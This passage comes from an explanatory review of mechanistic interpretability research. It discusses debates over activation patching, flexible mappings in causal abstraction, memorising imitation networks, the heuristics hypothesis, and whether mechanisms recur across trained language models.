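A fall of more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. At least three-quarters of the dimensions inside this MLP layer have no effect on its output, so a search has many dimensions to use in building such combinations. The researchers also showed that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one edit of the weights, the kind that ROME makes. This could explain why Peter Hase and colleagues were able to edit facts in places where causal tracing had not located them.

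In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), some of the researchers who developed the search method object to the test in the table's third row, which removes the part of a direction that cannot affect the output and checks whether the patch still works. In the toy network, raising the third unit by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so even the third unit's direction has a part that the test removes. After that removal, patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8, so the test rejects the unit that carries the signal.

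Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 result too weak to count as a discovery, since the patch flipped only 4.2% of answers. They point out that a percentage fall in preference can look large when the probabilities have barely changed. If the probability of the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, for example, the preference has roughly halved. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several parts often contribute to one answer, and that three parts with an effect of this size would together be enough to change it.

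The reply is convincing about the toy network, where Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction between the directions artificial, but less convincing about the contrast between the table's first two rows. If the layer normally passed on the order of the names, swapping all of its activations should have helped at least a little, unless another part of the layer cancelled the effect.

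Claims of a shared variable, and therefore of a rule, are the main ones at risk, because a patch could create a common factor that the network doesn't ordinarily use. The risk is highest for subspaces that researchers find by searching for the largest effect, such as the 22-dimensional one in Gemma4-12B. It is lower for the agreement axis that Schiffman found, because the method builds its axis from activations that occur on real prompts, and in the toy network such activations never involve the silent unit. Claims of heuristics are also safer, since they mostly rest on disabling whole neurons rather than specially chosen combinations of them.

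Wu and colleagues recommend using many examples to find a direction and then testing it on others. Makelov and colleagues had fitted each direction in a second experiment, about facts, to a single pair of facts, so each direction might just insert one answer.

### Mappings that do the work themselves

A patching test needs a mapping between the network's activations and the steps of the algorithm. Most studies restrict the mapping to individual neurons or linear directions, but the theory behind these tests, *causal abstraction*, allows more complicated mappings. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. The proof requires a few fairly mild conditions, chiefly that different inputs always produce different activations and that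 every layer can produce every output.

The machine with a million stored sums shows how this can happen. It enters a different internal state for each pair of numbers, and a researcher could label each state with the carry that column-by-column addition would produce. To change the carry for 47 + 85 from 1 to 0, the researcher would swap in a state that leads to 122 instead of 132. Every such test would succeed, even though the machine has no carry.

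Sutter and colleagues tried to match Pythia models to an algorithm that identifies which of two names a sentence repeats and then gives the other. With a flexible mapping, the match was perfect even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With a linear mapping, the match improved roughly in step with the model's own performance during training. The flexible mapping also failed on names it had not been fitted to, which suggests that it had memorised the others.

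The theorem undermines both kinds of claim in principle, because a bag of heuristics is also an algorithm. But it matters more for claims about rules, since researchers usually attach heuristics to single neurons, which leaves little freedom in choosing the mapping. Much of the evidence for shared variables uses linear directions. In Othello-GPT, for example, the first edits relied on a nonlinear probe, but adding simple directions later worked equally well.

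Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring linear mappings, which sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. Researchers can still check a mapping by applying it to an untrained network and to cases left out of the fit. The helix for numbers passed the second check when it predicted GPT-J's activations for numbers left out of its fit.

### An imitation that memorises

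The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku describe a second network, trained to imitate the model's MLPs. Even an accurate imitation may compute its results differently. Olah (2025) gives an example in an informal note, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, and asks readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

The original network in the example takes a list of numbers and removes any minus signs. It needs only two neurons for each position in the list, one for positive values and one for negative values. An imitation trained on random lists learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made 5% of the training examples the same list, three ones followed by zeros. The imitation now developed a feature that responded to this list and output the whole list at once, although the original processes it like any other. Training penalises the imitation for using many features at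 a time, and using one feature for the repeated list incurs a smaller penalty than using three.

In the original network, a small change to the first number affects only the first output, but the memorised feature links all three. When Olah also trained the imitation to match the original's response to small changes, the memorised feature disappeared. Whether this would work in a large model is unknown.

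The example could undermine claims that a network uses heuristics, because it makes a general method look like memorisation. One such claim rests on Claude's feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Researchers changed the original model's answer by replacing this feature, so its contribution does affect that model. But the original model could still calculate last digits with a periodic code, which an imitation trained to use few features might turn into a list of digit pairs. Olah mentions that many separate features can approximate a continuous representation and treats this mostly as a loss of simplicity, but it could also lead researchers to mistake a rule for a look-up table.

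### Heuristics as all there is

Researchers who agree about what an experiment found may still disagree about what to call it. *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that a bag of heuristics is a useful model of everything neural networks compute, and that learning more heuristics and more ways to combine them is enough for much more powerful systems. On this view, networks could still plan or search, but they would use heuristics to do it.

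The essay's main evidence is the work on arithmetic neurons and Othello-GPT. It argues that arithmetic is "literally the most algorithmic task out there", so if language models use heuristics for arithmetic, they probably use them for less orderly tasks too. The essay accepts that a model might eventually learn a general algorithm, but argues that models could become transformative before that happens.

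The 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that help add numbers, months and hours are a good test of the hypothesis that networks implement bundles of heuristics. The hypothesis can accommodate them because each neuron does something simple. But describing them as 28 separate heuristics would be accurate for each neuron and still omit the periodic arrangement that lets them add.

The hypothesis survives this test because it counts any simple logical or arithmetical operation as a heuristic, even the carrying step of a column-by-column adder. In the narrower sense, a heuristic helps on only part of the domain. Under the broad definition, almost any network would contain heuristics, much as almost any network would have a common basis under Schröder's reading of causal systematicity. The essay acknowledges that nearly anything can be described as a large enough bag of heuristics. Its more testable claim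 is that people will be able to understand the resulting descriptions, perhaps with help from AI. The essay estimates that explaining one answer might take between a thousand and a million heuristics.

It also warns of a *streetlight effect*, in which researchers find simple heuristics more often because these are easier to find. The studies of arithmetic support the warning, because researchers found the periodic groups only after they looked beyond single neurons.

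### Understanding in degrees

Beckmann and Queloz reject the view that a model must either understand or merely do statistics. They start from Wittgenstein's remark that one kind of understanding consists in "seeing connections", and they distinguish three levels of this kind. A model has *conceptual* understanding when one internal feature unites many appearances of the same thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does. It has *state-of-the-world* understanding when it connects features into facts and tracks changes. It has *principled* understanding when it stops relying on a collection of memorised facts and learns a circuit that connects them.

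Grokking is important evidence for the third level. Beckmann and Queloz cite work in which a network's complexity rose while it memorised and fell just as it began to generalise, as if it had replaced many memorised facts with one principle. But they add that a model can use several mechanisms side by side for the same task, which they call *parallel mechanisms*, and they think this makes its understanding radically unlike a person's.

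The evidence from grokking comes from small networks, and large ones may learn differently. In Pythia-6.9B, arithmetic heuristics developed gradually, with no sign that a general method replaced them. The solution a network reaches by grokking may also not stay compact. Schiffman's modular-addition networks were most compact just after grokking and later spread the same method over many more dimensions.

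The graded view describes the graph networks better than a simple yes or no would, because they contained both a path-extending method, which is part of a principle, and a heuristic about numbers of edges. But its three levels (concepts, facts and principles) classify what a model has learned and don't measure how much each mechanism contributes to an answer. The networks failed on two separate chains when the heuristic outweighed the general method, so a graded account needs to measure these contributions before it can predict where a model will go wrong.

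### Trusting what recurs

If many explanations fit one network, researchers could train several networks and trust only what they have in common. Schiffman proposes this criterion, arguing that a single network may contain accidents of its training. It also fits recent calls, noted by Barez and colleagues, for falsifiable and reproducible interpretability claims.

Schiffman trained three small transformers on sequences of four symbols, where the probability of each symbol depended only on the one before it. The networks' weights had almost nothing in common, but each network had a three-dimensional core, out of 64 dimensions, that was necessary and sufficient for the task. The cores pointed in nearly perpendicular directions but carried almost the same information, with correlations of about 0.99. A linear map fitted from one state of the core to the next also had nearly the same *eigenvalues*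 as the process that generated the sequences. The eigenvalues describe how quickly an earlier symbol's influence fades.

This is good evidence that the networks share something despite their different weights, but weaker evidence that they share one mechanism. A machine that stored a separate entry for each of the four symbols would give the same eigenvalues, unless its four states happened to lie in a plane. The sequences themselves would determine the order in which it visited those states. Networks trained on the same data can also learn the same shortcut. If counting edges works well on random graphs, many networks may do it, and the heuristic will recur as reliably as a rule would.

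If researchers put no limits on how an algorithm may be mapped onto a network, they could find the same algorithm in every network, including untrained ones, so its recurrence would not be evidence that the networks use it. A mechanism can also be real without recurring across networks. For example, networks trained on modular addition learn to use different frequencies, but each network fails when researchers remove the frequencies it uses.

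Schiffman's results on the Mary-and-John task show most directly why a recurring core need not be the only mechanism. In all six language models that had shared the agreement axis, a core at the end of the sentence was sufficient for choosing the name, and flipping it reversed the choice. But removing it left the behaviour largely intact. Performance fell close to chance only when Schiffman also removed a second core, at the position of the repeated name. A linear map fitted to predict one core from the other partly transferred between models, explaining 60% of the change in the final core on average, compared with 77% for a model's own map. All six models therefore share the same arrangement, but it has at least two parts, and finding either part in every model would not have revealed the other.
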